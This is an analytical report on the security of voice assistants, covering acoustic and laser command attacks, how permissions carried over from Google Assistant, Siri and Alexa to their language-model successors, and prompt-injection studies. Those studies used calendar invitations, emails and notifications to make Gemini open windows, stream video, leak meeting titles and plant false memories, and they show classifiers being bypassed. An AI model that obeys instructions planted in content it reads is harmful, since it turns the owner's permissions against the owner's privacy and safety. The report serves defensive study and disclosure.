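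An Echo normally turns down its playback after detecting its wake word, which was enough to make longer commands played through its own speaker unreliable. None of the synthetic voices could get it to dial a full phone number. The researchers then found a bug that kept the volume up. Using it, they switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, called a chosen number in 11 of 15, changed a linked calendar in 8 of 9, and bought something in all 5, though one purchase was the wrong product. Alexa asked for confirmation before purchases and calls, so the researchers included a "yes" in the attack audio.

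Attackers could also open a malicious skill that posed as Alexa and passed on everything the user said. In the household tests, the skill captured all 41 requests. Everyone noticed the device was slow, but only one person restarted it. A greater weakness of the attack was that everyone in the same room heard its commands, though nobody two rooms away did. Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity. An Echo could in principle ignore wake words from its own loudspeaker, because its software has access to the audio it plays.

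### What speaker recognition stopped

Speaker recognition compares a voice with samples the owner recorded earlier. Google calls its version Voice Match, and Apple's makes an iPhone respond to "Hey Siri" only in a voice like the owner's. On phones, this stopped most strangers' voices from waking the assistant, but it was still fairly weak protection. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, then tried 89 others, and 35 of them woke it. Sugawara and colleagues trained four phones and tablets on a woman's voice. They found a voice that each device accepted among the 18 English voices on a single text-to-speech website.

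On both Android and iOS, the check also applied only to the wake phrase. When Sugawara and colleagues woke the devices in a female voice and gave the command in a male one, the assistants carried it out. An attacker could therefore play a recording of the owner saying "Hey Siri" and then give a command in any voice.

Smart speakers offered even less protection. In 2020 speaker recognition was off by default on them, and its main purpose was to give each member of a household the right calendar or music. If the owner turned it on, Google Home and Alexa speakers blocked purchases by unfamiliar voices, presumably because they could not identify which account to charge, but they still let those voices unlock doors.

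Manufacturers had reasons not to be stricter. Carlini and colleagues noted that owners are more likely to turn off a system that sometimes rejects them, and that a kitchen speaker has to work for the whole family. They also cited earlier work that imitated President George W. Bush's voice using ten minutes of his speech.

### How much damage a fixed list allowed

The fixed list of commands on older assistants helped keep the damage from voice attacks small, because an attacker could only ask for what engineers had already built, one command at a time. The attacker also usually had to bring equipment within range of a particular device. Commands hidden in a popular video or radio broadcast could have reached more people, but the attacker would have had little control over what happened next.

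But the list included some powerful commands. Sugawara and colleagues opened a garage door without giving any code. The front-door lock they tested required a spoken PIN but allowed unlimited guesses. At 13 seconds a guess, a program could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 36 hours, and it eventually opened the door. Alexa's own PIN system, by contrast, stopped after three wrong attempts. Through Google Assistant, the team also unlocked a Tesla without a PIN, and they opened a Ford and started its engine. They could not drive either car away, because the Tesla would not start without its key nearby and the Ford's engine stopped as soon as they shifted out of "Park".

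The older assistants had no link between reading messages and sending them, but this did not always keep messages private. Yan and colleagues got around it by having the assistant read a message aloud and listening to the answer.

The old design limited the number of victims and the variety of attacks much better than it limited the harm to any one victim. The most helpful checks, such as limiting PIN guesses or requiring a car's key, were separate from the list. All these results come from demonstrations, mostly on the researchers' own devices and accounts, so they don't show how often criminals used the methods.

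### What carries over to model-based assistants

All of these experiments predate Gemini, Siri AI and Alexa+, so their success rates are weak evidence about those assistants. How each attack worked is a better guide to whether it still matters.

Ultrasound, vibration and lasers act on the microphone, before any software interprets the words. Zhang and colleagues found that the range at which attacks worked differed greatly between devices running the same assistant, because of their hardware. Yan and colleagues tested this more directly by installing the same version of Android on a phone they could attack and one they could not. The attack still worked only on the first phone, suggesting that the phone's body made the difference. Replacing an assistant's command list with a language model therefore does not block these attacks. An old Echo that gets Alexa+ keeps the same microphones. Newer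 devices may well have better ones, but that would be a change in hardware.

Distorted speech is more sensitive to the switch because attackers tuned it to particular recognition software, so new software would probably require new recordings. Carlini and colleagues expected attackers to keep the advantage for as long as people and machines process speech differently, which they still do. Skill squatting may have become harder. Kumar and colleagues used single words, but a language model can use the rest of a sentence to work out that someone asking about the price of coal doesn't want to make a call. The attack that makes an Echo command itself depends on the device failing to filter out its own playback, and a better model doesn't provide that filter.

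A successful attack can probably do more now than it could on the old assistants. Long commands often failed on those assistants because the software had to get every important word right, and an attacker who wanted several actions had to deliver a command for each. A model can often understand a garbled sentence and work out the intermediate steps itself. Unless the model refuses, one short phrase might now be enough to make it find a private message and send it to someone, so the attacker wouldn't need a hidden microphone to pick up the assistant's answer.

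Attackers also have less need for lasers, now that instructions in an email or a calendar entry can reach the model as text. Speaker recognition is no help there, because the owner's real voice wakes the assistant before it reads the stranger's words. The old attacks at least required the attacker to get a sound, a beam of light or a skill to the device:

| Attacker's position | Channel | Actions reached or commands recognised on the old assistants |
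|---|---|---|
| Within about 3.5 metres, or anywhere if a nearby loudspeaker plays the recording | Distorted speech | Waking the phone, switching on airplane mode, calling a number |
| From 2 cm to a few metres away | Ultrasound through the air | Making calls, opening websites, switching on airplane mode, setting a car's navigation |
| Anywhere, after hiding a device under the victim's table | Ultrasound through the tabletop | Reading text messages aloud, making calls, taking photos |
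| In line of sight, up to at least 110 metres | Laser light on the microphone | Opening doors and garages, shopping, unlocking cars |
| Anywhere, after publishing a skill | A name that Alexa confuses with another skill's | Opening the attacker's skill in place of the intended one |
| Anywhere, through a radio skill, or in Bluetooth range after a brief visit | The Echo's own loudspeaker | Controlling lights, making calls, shopping, changing the calendar, recording requests |

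## Which permissions and settings the new assistants took over

An attacker who gets a command to Gemini or Alexa+ can use only what the assistant can access. Owners granted much of that access years earlier, when they set up the previous assistant.

Access can pass to a new assistant in three ways. If the maker puts the assistant inside an existing app, the app keeps its operating-system permissions. If the user stays signed in to the same account, the assistant can use the account's settings and its links to other services, such as a calendar or smart lights. If the assistant becomes the default, it takes over the wake phrase, the power button and, on Android, the ability to view the screen. Each kind of access has to be turned off separately, so removing the contacts permission, for example, doesn't stop the assistant from controlling a linked door lock.

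### Gemini inside the Google app

Android had no permissions to transfer from Google Assistant to Gemini, because both used those of the Google app. Assistant ran largely inside that app, and the app hosts Gemini even on phones whose owners have downloaded a separate Gemini app, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Gemini can use the camera, microphone, contacts and location if the owner has allowed the Google app to use them, so anyone who once allowed this for Assistant had already allowed it for Gemini. Owners have to change these permissions under "Google" in the phone's settings.

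The Google app also kept the default assistant role. Google's *Get started with the Gemini mobile app* tells Android owners to make the Google app their default assistant in order to use Gemini. Google explains that people who had trained Assistant to recognise their voice could say "Hey Google" to Gemini right away. Sharma reported that when Google began removing Assistant in September 2026, Gemini also took over on compatible watches and headphones paired with the phone.

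For a while, including in November 2024, Gemini accessed the dialler, call and message logs, and contacts partly through Google Assistant, according to Google (2024). Google told users at the time that some of Assistant's settings still applied when Gemini passed it a task, such as reading out incoming messages. Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* says that Gemini may use Assistant for some actions even when the relevant app is not connected to Gemini.

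Google then gave Gemini its own tool, Utilities, for basic tasks such as turning on the torch, so Gemini no longer had to go through Assistant for them. 9to5Google found Utilities enabled by default. As Gemini took over more tasks from Assistant, the owner's old Assistant settings had less effect.

### What Google carried over from the account

Google promises in *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant* to use "some preferences and history" from Assistant, while VietNamNet reports that most relevant settings transfer. The help pages for individual features are more exact and show that Google treated some settings quite differently from others.

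Gemini took over Personal Results, an Assistant setting for answers that drew on the user's own information, such as emails and contacts. WhatsApp works in Gemini automatically if the phone's permissions and other settings allow it. But according to Google, people who had turned Personal Results off before moving from Assistant may have to connect WhatsApp themselves. Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android* includes the same exception for ordinary texts, but its page on phone calls does not.

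So a refusal given to Assistant could carry over to Gemini, at least for messages. The match was imprecise because Personal Results covered personal information in general, while Gemini has a separate connection for each app. Google had to guess what the old refusal meant for each app, and the word "may" leaves some doubt about whether every refusal carried over. People who had left Personal Results on and whose permissions were in order didn't have to make a new decision about the connection, so Gemini fully inherited their permission for an assistant to send messages.

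For adults in some regions, Google may also copy up to 90 days of requests to call or message people, such as "Send a message to Sasha", from the account's older activity record into Gemini's. The copied requests give Gemini no new permission, but they help Gemini identify which Sasha the user means and select WhatsApp or an ordinary text.

Assistant's lock screen settings do not apply to the apps connected to Gemini. When Google was adding calls and messages from a locked phone in late 2024, Android Authority found the feature off by default, and Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* still describes it as opt-in. People who had texted from a locked phone with Assistant therefore had to allow it again, while those who had restricted Assistant on the lock screen can't rely on that restriction and have to check Gemini's own settings.

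Google has also asked owners before adding some new kinds of access. For example, connecting Gemini to Autofill, which fills in forms with the owner's details, is "strictly opt-in", according to Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*.

### What each switch stops

Gemini's Connected Apps settings list the apps and services it can use. If a user disconnects WhatsApp there, Gemini can no longer start WhatsApp messages or calls. It can't read stored WhatsApp conversations even when the app is connected.

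Disconnecting WhatsApp does not affect Device assistance, a tool that lets Gemini read and answer notifications, including those for new WhatsApp messages. If Mum sends a WhatsApp message asking "Are you on your way?", Gemini can still read it out and send her a reply. The tool was formerly called Utilities, as Li confirms in *Gemini on Pixel 11 Pro testing ‘Device help’ tool*, and some of Google's help pages still use the old name.

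To prevent that, the owner can disconnect Device assistance, but Gemini then also loses control of alarms, music and the phone's settings. The owner can instead turn off only the Google app's notification access. That switch is in Android's settings, under "Special app access", according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*.

Gemini keeps its access to the phone's contacts after the owner disconnects WhatsApp, because the Google app holds the contacts permission, which is a separate setting. Removing that permission hides only the contacts stored solely on the phone, since Gemini can also use those saved in the Google account.

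| Switch | What turning it off stops | What Gemini can still do |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, in Connected Apps | Starting WhatsApp messages and calls | Read and answer WhatsApp notifications; use contacts |
| Phone or Messages, in Connected Apps | Calling or texting through the phone's default app | Use WhatsApp; answer messages from their notifications |
| Device assistance, in Connected Apps | Reading and answering notifications; controlling alarms, media and phone settings | Make calls; send new messages |
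| Google app's notification access, in Android's settings | Reading and answering notifications from any app | Make calls; send new messages; set alarms |
| Google app's contacts permission | Using contacts stored only on the phone | Use contacts saved in the Google account |
| Google app's text-message permission | Texting through Messages | Make calls; use WhatsApp |
| Google app's precise location | Getting the precise location through the Google app | Receive it from another Google service, such as Maps |
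| Keep activity, in Gemini's settings | Saving new chats in the activity record; using Gmail and other Google Workspace apps | Call, text, and use WhatsApp and Device assistance on an Android phone |

Google documents most of this, though across several pages. But no single switch matches a decision people are likely to want to make, such as keeping Gemini out of WhatsApp altogether. The person in the example needs to change at least two switches, which are in different settings menus if they want to keep their alarms, and nothing in the second switch's name indicates that it affects WhatsApp.

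### The July 2025 change

The last switch in the table, then called Gemini Apps Activity, caused a public argument in 2025. Google now calls it Keep activity on some pages and History on others. It controls whether Google saves a user's chats in an activity record and may use them to improve its products, including by training its models. Until July 2025, Gemini could not use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp or Utilities with the setting off, according to Li's *Gemini will soon work as your Android assistant even with 'Activity' disabled*. Users who wanted Gemini to set a timer therefore had to let Google keep the record.

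In June 2025 Google emailed users that from 7 July all four tools would work "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". The first report in Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025) found the wording worrying, partly because Google didn't explain where to turn the tools off. *No thanks* (2025), from the security company Malwarebytes, said Gemini could now interact with other companies' apps "regardless of your previous settings", and objected to Google turning on settings that people had never asked for. Kaspersky's *Is a Gemini AI update about to kill privacy* said the access came "without your explicit consent".

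Google replied that the update was good for users because they could now send messages, make calls and set timers without Google reviewing their chats or using them to improve its models. It said it would still keep the chats for up to 72 hours to provide the service, keep it secure and process any feedback. The German news site heise online took much the same view, under the headline *Less data for training*.

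Under Google's 2026 privacy notice, human reviewers may still help examine chats when activity is off, to protect Google, its users and the public. If the user sends feedback, Google can also collect the last 24 hours of chats and keep what it reviews for up to three years.

Google and its critics were mostly arguing about different questions. Google was addressing data use, meaning what happens to the record of a conversation, while the critics were also worried about authority to act, meaning what Gemini may do on the phone. Google had the better case on data use, since people who had kept activity on just to make calls could now turn it off. But the critics had a point about authority. Someone who had turned activity off and never touched the individual tools had an assistant that couldn't send messages before the change but could afterward, provided the phone's permissions allowed it.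 The 72-hour limit doesn't help with that, because deleting the chat doesn't undo a message sent to the wrong person.

Malwarebytes also thought Google was contradicting itself, since the email promised that features people had already turned off would stay off. The two statements are consistent if they refer to different settings. WhatsApp stayed disconnected for people who had disconnected it directly. Turning activity off had also blocked WhatsApp as a side effect, and people who had done only that lost the block. Google could have avoided much of the alarm by explaining this in the email.

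Google's reassurance was also too broad. It told Malwarebytes that if users disabled an app connection, Gemini would not have access to information from that app. But on its current WhatsApp help page, Google warns that Gemini can still reach notifications if Device assistance is connected.

The activity switch still affects both how data is used and what Gemini is allowed to do. Turning it off disconnects Gemini from Gmail and the rest of Google Workspace, and turning it on again restores access to every app the user had connected before. Someone who turns it on only to save a conversation may therefore also restore email access they set up two years earlier.

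### What carried over to Siri AI

Owners had granted the old Siri few permissions that a new one could inherit. Siri's access comes from private entitlements, so Apple could keep or extend it through an update without prompting the owner for each type of data. According to MacRumors, Siri AI now reaches much more of the owner's content through a search index that Apple overhauled.

The main decision left to the owner is whether to use Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its language-model features. Apple (2026) offered Siri AI to people who enable Apple Intelligence on a supported device set to a supported language. Some of them had not really chosen to enable it, because Apple had turned it on by default outside the European Union from iOS 18.3, according to heise online's *Siri learns from apps*. However, the first users had asked for the new Siri by joining a waitlist.

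It is unclear from Apple's condition about enabling Apple Intelligence whether users are also asked for narrower permissions, such as letting Siri AI search their email. Gizmodo's *Here’s When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI* describes access to calendars and emails as something users can allow, which suggests a further choice.

It also leaves open whether Siri AI follows the choices owners had made under "Learn from this app", one of the few controls they had over the old Siri. This setting was on for every installed app once the owner had activated Siri or Apple Intelligence, heise online found, and the owner could turn it off app by app. Someone who had done so for a bank and a clinic would probably not want to do it again. When a user of Apple's support forum asked in March 2026 for a single switch covering all apps, the top-ranking reply couldn't offer one (Andvari, 2026,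 *Do I have to turn off "Learn from this App*). The setting is about what Siri may learn from an app, so turning it off wouldn't necessarily stop Siri from acting in that app.

### What carried over to Alexa+

Much of what Alexa can reach is in the customer's Amazon account. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* lists notes, calendars, emails and linked accounts among the things Alexa uses to answer requests, and purchases use the account's default payment and delivery settings. When a customer upgrades to Alexa+, the account stays the same.

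According to Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices*, the upgrade keeps existing settings and preferences. It also seems to keep smart-home connections and routines, because Amazon's instructions for sharing Alexa+ include a suggestion that households combining their devices under one account choose the account with the most devices, connections and routines, to reduce later set-up.

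Some customers never requested the upgrade. Amazon told Prime members with Echo devices by email that it would update the devices, and that this "won't require any action from you". They could return to the old assistant by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Stuff objected that Amazon should have asked for consent first. The exit command is useful, but only if a customer notices the change, and in a shared house the person who notices may not be the person whose calendar is linked.

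*Activate and Set Up Alexa+* describes an introduction in which the assistant learns the customer's name and interests, creates profiles for the household and offers to recognise voices. It lists no step for reviewing the accounts, locks or skills that the customer linked to the old Alexa. Amazon's *General Questions about Alexa+* doesn't explain what carries over either, and refers customers to the existing privacy settings. Neither page covers what happens to contacts or calling. Based on Thurrott's report, they probably carry over too, but customers have to check in the Alexa app to be sure.

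Skills, the voice apps from outside developers, carried over least reliably. Aiir, a company that supplies them to radio stations, warned in *Skills on Alexa+* that Alexa+ did not appear to support original skills. Listeners who lost their station had to leave Alexa+ to get it back.

Amazon may send more customer information to developers whose skills work with Alexa+. It generally doesn't share personal information with developers by default, though customers can allow more, for example by letting a restaurant skill have their name and email address. With Alexa+, however, Amazon may also share relevant information from a customer's other interactions with its services. In Amazon's example, when a customer asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, the developer might receive details of earlier conversations about snorkelling gear and beaches. The skill would look the same to a customer who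 linked it years ago, although its developer may now receive more of their information.

Two other settings changed to allow more access. Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word. Amazon also withdrew the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting on 28 March 2025 as part of the launch, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon drops ‘Do Not Send Voice Recordings’ setting with AI upgrade*. Some Echo owners had used that setting to keep recordings out of Amazon's cloud, and their refusal did not carry over.

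### Whether to ask again

There is a reasonable case for carrying settings over. Most people expect their phone to keep working after an update, and would be annoyed to find that it no longer calls the office. The loss could be serious for someone who cannot use a touchscreen and normally rings a carer by voice, since they might have no way to call until another person found the right settings page. Asking again about contacts, calls, texts, notifications, the calendar and the lights would also produce half a dozen prompts at once, and many people would probably accept them all without reading. The Android research also found that people's first answers usually matched their later wishes.

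But those answers were about apps that kept doing roughly the same job. One of Google's examples for Gemini is to ask what Sasha wrote and then say "Reply saying no, but in a nice way". This uses the same access as reading the message aloud, but the model now writes the refusal. Users may welcome that, but they would be agreeing to something different, and asking them once, at the upgrade, would take far less of their attention than a prompt before every message.

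The accessibility argument is strongest for preserving what people already did with the old assistant, so that "Call Mum" still works on the day of the switch. It gives much less support to letting the new model search linked accounts for new purposes without first asking the owner, and a company could ask aloud if the owner can't use the screen.

Earlier refusals are easier to handle, because no one loses a feature they were using if the new assistant respects every refusal given to the old one. Google came fairly close to this with Personal Results and messaging, while Amazon did the opposite when it withdrew the voice-recording setting.

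If a company asks owners for permission again, it will usually have to enforce their answer itself, because Android has no separate settings for reading a notification, replying to it and using it to plan something else. If an owner allows only reading, the Google app still holds the whole permission, and the owner depends on Google's software to use only that part.

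## How text from outsiders can use the assistant's permissions

A stranger who wants to use the permissions on someone's phone can start by sending the owner a calendar invitation, because the assistant reads invitations.

### From an invitation to an action

Suppose the owner asks, "What's on today?" The model calls the calendar tool, and the day's events enter its context, the text that it continues. Normally the model then summarises the day. But if an event's title contains an instruction, the model may follow it and write a second tool call, which the software runs with the assistant's permissions.

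The stranger contributed only the title, and the one error was the model's, when it treated part of its data as a request.

Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, divides the possible results into two kinds. In action poisoning, the attacker influences which action the assistant takes. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the model instead opens a malicious web page with the email's text attached to the page's address. In data poisoning, the attacker influences the details of an action. For example, a user asks the assistant to message their mum, and it sends the message to the attacker.

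Data poisoning is probably harder to notice than an action the user didn't request. If a web page opens when someone asked only for a summary, it looks out of place whatever its address. But someone who asked the assistant to send a message expects it to do so, and may not check the number.

Even a harmless action can help an attacker if it stores text. In Apple's example, an instruction in outside text could lead the model to set a timer and write further instructions in the timer's label. When the user later asks which timers are running, those instructions enter a new conversation, this time from the user's own clock. Apple therefore doesn't treat setting a timer as always safe.

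Apple advises developers to distrust any input from an external entity, including the calendar, because anyone can send an invitation. For a device assistant, this rule covers all outside text. Developers can put markers around such text to tell the model that it is untrusted, a technique called spotlighting. But Apple classes this as a probabilistic defence, because an attacker may be able to write text that cancels the markers' effect. Apple describes the underlying problem as an active research area and advises developers to work out how exposed their app is and reduce the risk.

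### Three conditions for stealing data

A phone assistant easily meets the first two conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta", access to private data and exposure to untrusted content.

The third condition, a way to send data out, is easier to meet than it sounds. Sending a text message counts, but so does opening a web page, because a web address can contain extra text and the browser sends the whole address to the site's server. If the owner stops the assistant from sending texts and emails, it could still pass on the calendar's contents this way.

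Removing any one of the three conditions would prevent this kind of theft, but other kinds of harm require fewer of them. An attacker who wants the assistant to open a window in the owner's home doesn't need it to read anything private or send anything out. Apple therefore widens the third condition to cover any action with a side effect, such as spending money, deleting photos or operating a device. The first condition isn't needed for physical actions, so an assistant that reads invitations and controls a window has enough access to cause harm.

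### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reports the best-documented attacks on a device assistant. The researchers attacked Google's live service through Gemini's web app, its mobile app and a version of Google Assistant that ran on Gemini. They used only their own accounts and homes.

The attacker in these scenarios needs the victim's email address and a laptop, but no expertise in machine learning. The researchers put their instructions in text that Gemini would read during ordinary use, mainly the titles of calendar invitations and the subject lines of emails. The instructions took effect only when the victim asked Gemini about their meetings or email. Because many people do this several times a day, the researchers called it a "1/2-click" attack.

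A Google Calendar setting can keep out strangers' invitations. It lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email, but the researchers expected few people to change the default. They also pointed out that the attacker might be a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whom the calendar would recognise as a known sender.

They sorted 14 scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each:

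| Class | What happens | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Outside text changes Gemini's replies in the current conversation | Abusive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Outside text changes what Gemini saves for later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Text from a service leads to an action in the same service | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
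| Automatic agent invocation | Text from one service leads to an action in another | Opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), controlling lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading attack (critical) |

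The paper counts all 14 attacks as demonstrated, but it describes new experiments for only 11. It bases its phishing claim on the spam experiment, in which Gemini showed the victim a link that the attacker had chosen. For disinformation, it relies on earlier work by the researcher Johann Rehberger. It only proposes the self-spreading attack, in which an attacker who could steal email contacts through Gemini could send the same malicious email to each contact.

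The researchers generally tested each scenario on one of the three assistants, and they don't report how often the attacks worked. The study is strong evidence that these attacks were possible against a product in wide use in early 2025, but it doesn't show how likely a typical attempt was to succeed.

### From the calendar to the windows

The attack that opened the windows is the most instructive of these, because Google had designed Gemini to keep its services separate. An orchestrator, which was a language model, planned how to answer the user and passed tasks to agents. Each agent handled one service with its own tools. For example, the calendar agent could list or delete events, and the Google Home agent could operate household devices.

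Two rules separated the agents. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the calendar agent couldn't call the Google Home agent itself. Each agent's context was also private, and the orchestrator received only the agent's output. An instruction in a calendar entry should therefore have been able to trigger only calendar tools.

When the user asked about the week's events, the calendar agent's output had to include their titles, one of which the attacker had written. That output became part of the context of the orchestrator, which could start any agent. When the user then thanked Gemini for reading out the events, the attacker's text was still in the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which opened the windows.

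The calendar agent never exceeded its permissions, and the Google Home agent accepted commands only from the orchestrator. The separation failed because the calendar's text could influence a model that had access to everything. Stricter separation between the agents wouldn't solve this alone, because any assistant that combines information from several services needs a central component that receives their output.

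Inheritance matters here because many people connected their homes to Google long before Gemini. Someone who had linked a motorised window to open it by voice had already created the connection this attack used.

### How Gemini used other apps' permissions

The last class of attack used Utilities, the tool now called Device assistance, which could also open web addresses. On a phone, some addresses open an app instead of a web page. For example, a link to a Zoom meeting opens Zoom.

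Nassi and colleagues used this to stream video of the victim. After the victim asked about their meetings and thanked Gemini, Utilities opened a Zoom link, and the phone joined the attacker's meeting with its camera on. Zoom used the camera permission the victim had given it for video calls, so Gemini didn't need its own camera permission. The researchers got the same result with an email instead of an invitation.

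This attack involves two deputies. The attacker's text got Gemini to open Zoom, and Gemini's request got Zoom to use the camera. In 2011, Felt and colleagues proposed a rule for Android apps that would limit Zoom's permissions to those the requesting app also had. The rule might not have helped here, because many owners have also allowed the Google app to use the camera.

An attacker could also benefit from having Gemini open an ordinary web page. The page's server received the phone's internet address, which the researchers used to estimate its location. Turning off Gemini's location permission wouldn't have prevented this, since any website receives a visitor's internet address. The page could also start downloading a file. In another experiment, Gemini added the titles of six meetings to the web address it opened, which sent them to the attacker's server. An email version of the experiment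 sent the subject line of one message. This shows that data could leave by that route, though the amount sent was much less than a copy of someone's inbox.

These attacks worked only on Android, where the operating system let the assistant open other apps. Gemini had fewer tools of this kind on an iPhone. The difference came from the operating system's permissions, since the language model could be the same on both.

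### How the paper scored the risk

The researchers adapted the study's rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for cars. They scored each attack's impact and likelihood, then looked up the rating for that combination in a table. Impact is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack.

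| Factor | Without new defences | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing degree) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work inside) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User's part | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |

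For most of the attacks, this gives:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Phishing scores slightly lower because the victim also has to type in their details. The word "likely" is misleading, however, because all six factors measure how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often Gemini would follow the instruction or how many people want to carry out such an attack.

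According to the paper's abstract, 73% of the threats are high risk or above, but the paper lists ten of the 14 at those levels, which is 71%. Counting the calendar and email routes to video streaming separately would give 11 out of 15, or 73%, though the paper doesn't explain the figure.

Nassi and colleagues then estimated the likelihood if an assistant had five further defences. These included checking the agents' inputs and outputs, limiting how many agents one request could start, and comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside text. The new average is:

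(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

This counts as "unlikely", which reduces every threat to medium risk or below. But the researchers didn't build the defences or attack them. The second column of the table is their judgement of what an attacker would need with the defences in place.

A small change in that judgement would also change the result. "Unlikely" ends at 1.2, so one more point on any factor would give 8/6, or 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely". For example, if the attacker needed a computing degree instead of a doctorate, the risk of email theft would rise from medium to high.

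### Google's response and a second round

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop its defences. In a statement dated 26 June, Google thanked them and said their report had accelerated work already under way. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks against Google's own product.

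Google deployed several defences before the paper came out. It made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, including those that crossed between apps or controlled devices. It also improved the checks that separate safe links from suspicious ones, and added classifiers, programs trained to recognise malicious instructions in the content that Gemini reads. Google reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defences worked against them. These tests were internal and started from attacks that Google already knew.

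Yair, who works at the security company SafeBreach, tried again that summer, using message notifications, which Gemini could read aloud through Utilities. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Gemini now refused every attempt that used the approach from the first study, so Google's defences had worked against the attack they were built for. But Yair found another way past them by trial and error, and could again open windows, switch on a boiler and start a Zoom stream.

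Notifications gave attackers more routes than invitations had, because any app that shows messages from other people could deliver the text, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and SMS. The attacker didn't need to get a malicious app onto the phone (The Hacker News, 2026). Refusing permissions to every doubtful app would not have made the owner any safer, because the assistant itself read the notifications. Turning off the Google app's notification access would have closed this route, but it would also have stopped the assistant from reading messages aloud.

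The attacks in the second study also had lasting effects, unlike those in the first. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory and set up a daily task to read the user's recent messages. The memory belongs to the Google account, so SafeBreach warned that an attack through a phone could also affect Gemini on the owner's tablet, computer or smart speaker.

In another demonstration, Gemini announced a fake message from the victim's manager asking the victim to upload research documents to a shared folder. An attacker could also have Gemini attribute a message to someone named in the other notifications, without knowing the name in advance. Someone who is driving and listening to their messages can't easily check the screen. Because the victim carries out the harmful action, the attacker needs the assistant only to read notifications and talk. Removing the assistant's permission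 to send messages or open apps would not prevent this attack.

SafeBreach reported these attacks on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had stopped them. SafeBreach published the details in June 2026 to draw attention to what SecurityWeek describes as persistent risks. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims.

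Yair's success is a reason to doubt the "unlikely" score in the first paper, which he co-wrote. That score was based on the assumption that getting past good defences would take months of work, detailed inside knowledge and a cluster of processors. He reported a way past Google's actual defences less than two months after Google's statement. This suggests that a skilled person can find gaps with less effort than the researchers had supposed, though it isn't a direct test of their estimate because Google hadn't deployed the exact set of defences that the paper scored.

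SafeBreach concludes more broadly that as long as one model receives both the system's instructions and outsiders' text, an attacker only has to seem legitimate enough. The company sells security testing, so it has an interest in the problem continuing, but the two rounds fit its account fairly well. Google twice stopped the attacks it had been shown, and neither fix removed the shared context that made them possible.

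### A test of Apple's on-device model

The nearest published test on Apple's side concerns a different part of the system, the small on-device language model in Apple Intelligence. Other companies' apps can use this model, for instance to summarise a user's workouts. Apple places filters around it to block malicious inputs and unwanted outputs.

Researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, tried to make this model produce output of their choosing by combining one technique for overriding its instructions with another for getting past the filters. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* gives a success rate of 76% over 100 random prompts. The researchers told Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple strengthened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC saw no sign that attackers had used the method.

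RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than a million people were using vulnerable apps. It reached this rough figure by counting App Store reviews and assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one.

The test shows that filters on a widely used model could fail most of the time against a determined attacker. It shows much less about permissions, because a successful attack would have reached only the data and functions of the app using the model, such as the health records in a fitness app, and would not have involved Siri's private entitlements. The researchers measured whether the model produced the output they wanted, which was an insult in their published example. They didn't measure how often an attack could take data out of a real app. The test also predates Siri AI, so the 76% doesn't estimate how often Siri AI would follow instructions in a malicious email.

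### Tests since July 2026

Much less is known about the assistants people use now. Siri AI was released to the public in September 2026. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that the journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests on it that week. These requests tested what Siri AI could do for its owner. As of early December, no one seems to have published a test of whether text from an outsider can redirect it.

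The same appears to be true of Alexa+. Loynds (2026), in *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?*, found that most known attacks on Alexa devices required physical access or relied on flaws that Amazon had already fixed. This is mildly reassuring about the old attacks, but Alexa+ also reads emails that families forward to it, and the finding doesn't cover attacks that nobody has publicly looked for.

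The SafeBreach work is still the most recent detailed study of attacks on Gemini through outside text, although its experiments date from 2025. Two reports from July 2026 concern other kinds of attack. Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (2026) covers a flaw that requires the attacker to be holding the phone. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes commands hidden in sound that made the assistant on a Doubao phone, a Chinese handset already on sale, text the owner's live location to an attacker. The second report suggests that assistants on current phones can still combine several apps to serve a stranger, although the commands in this case were sound rather than text.

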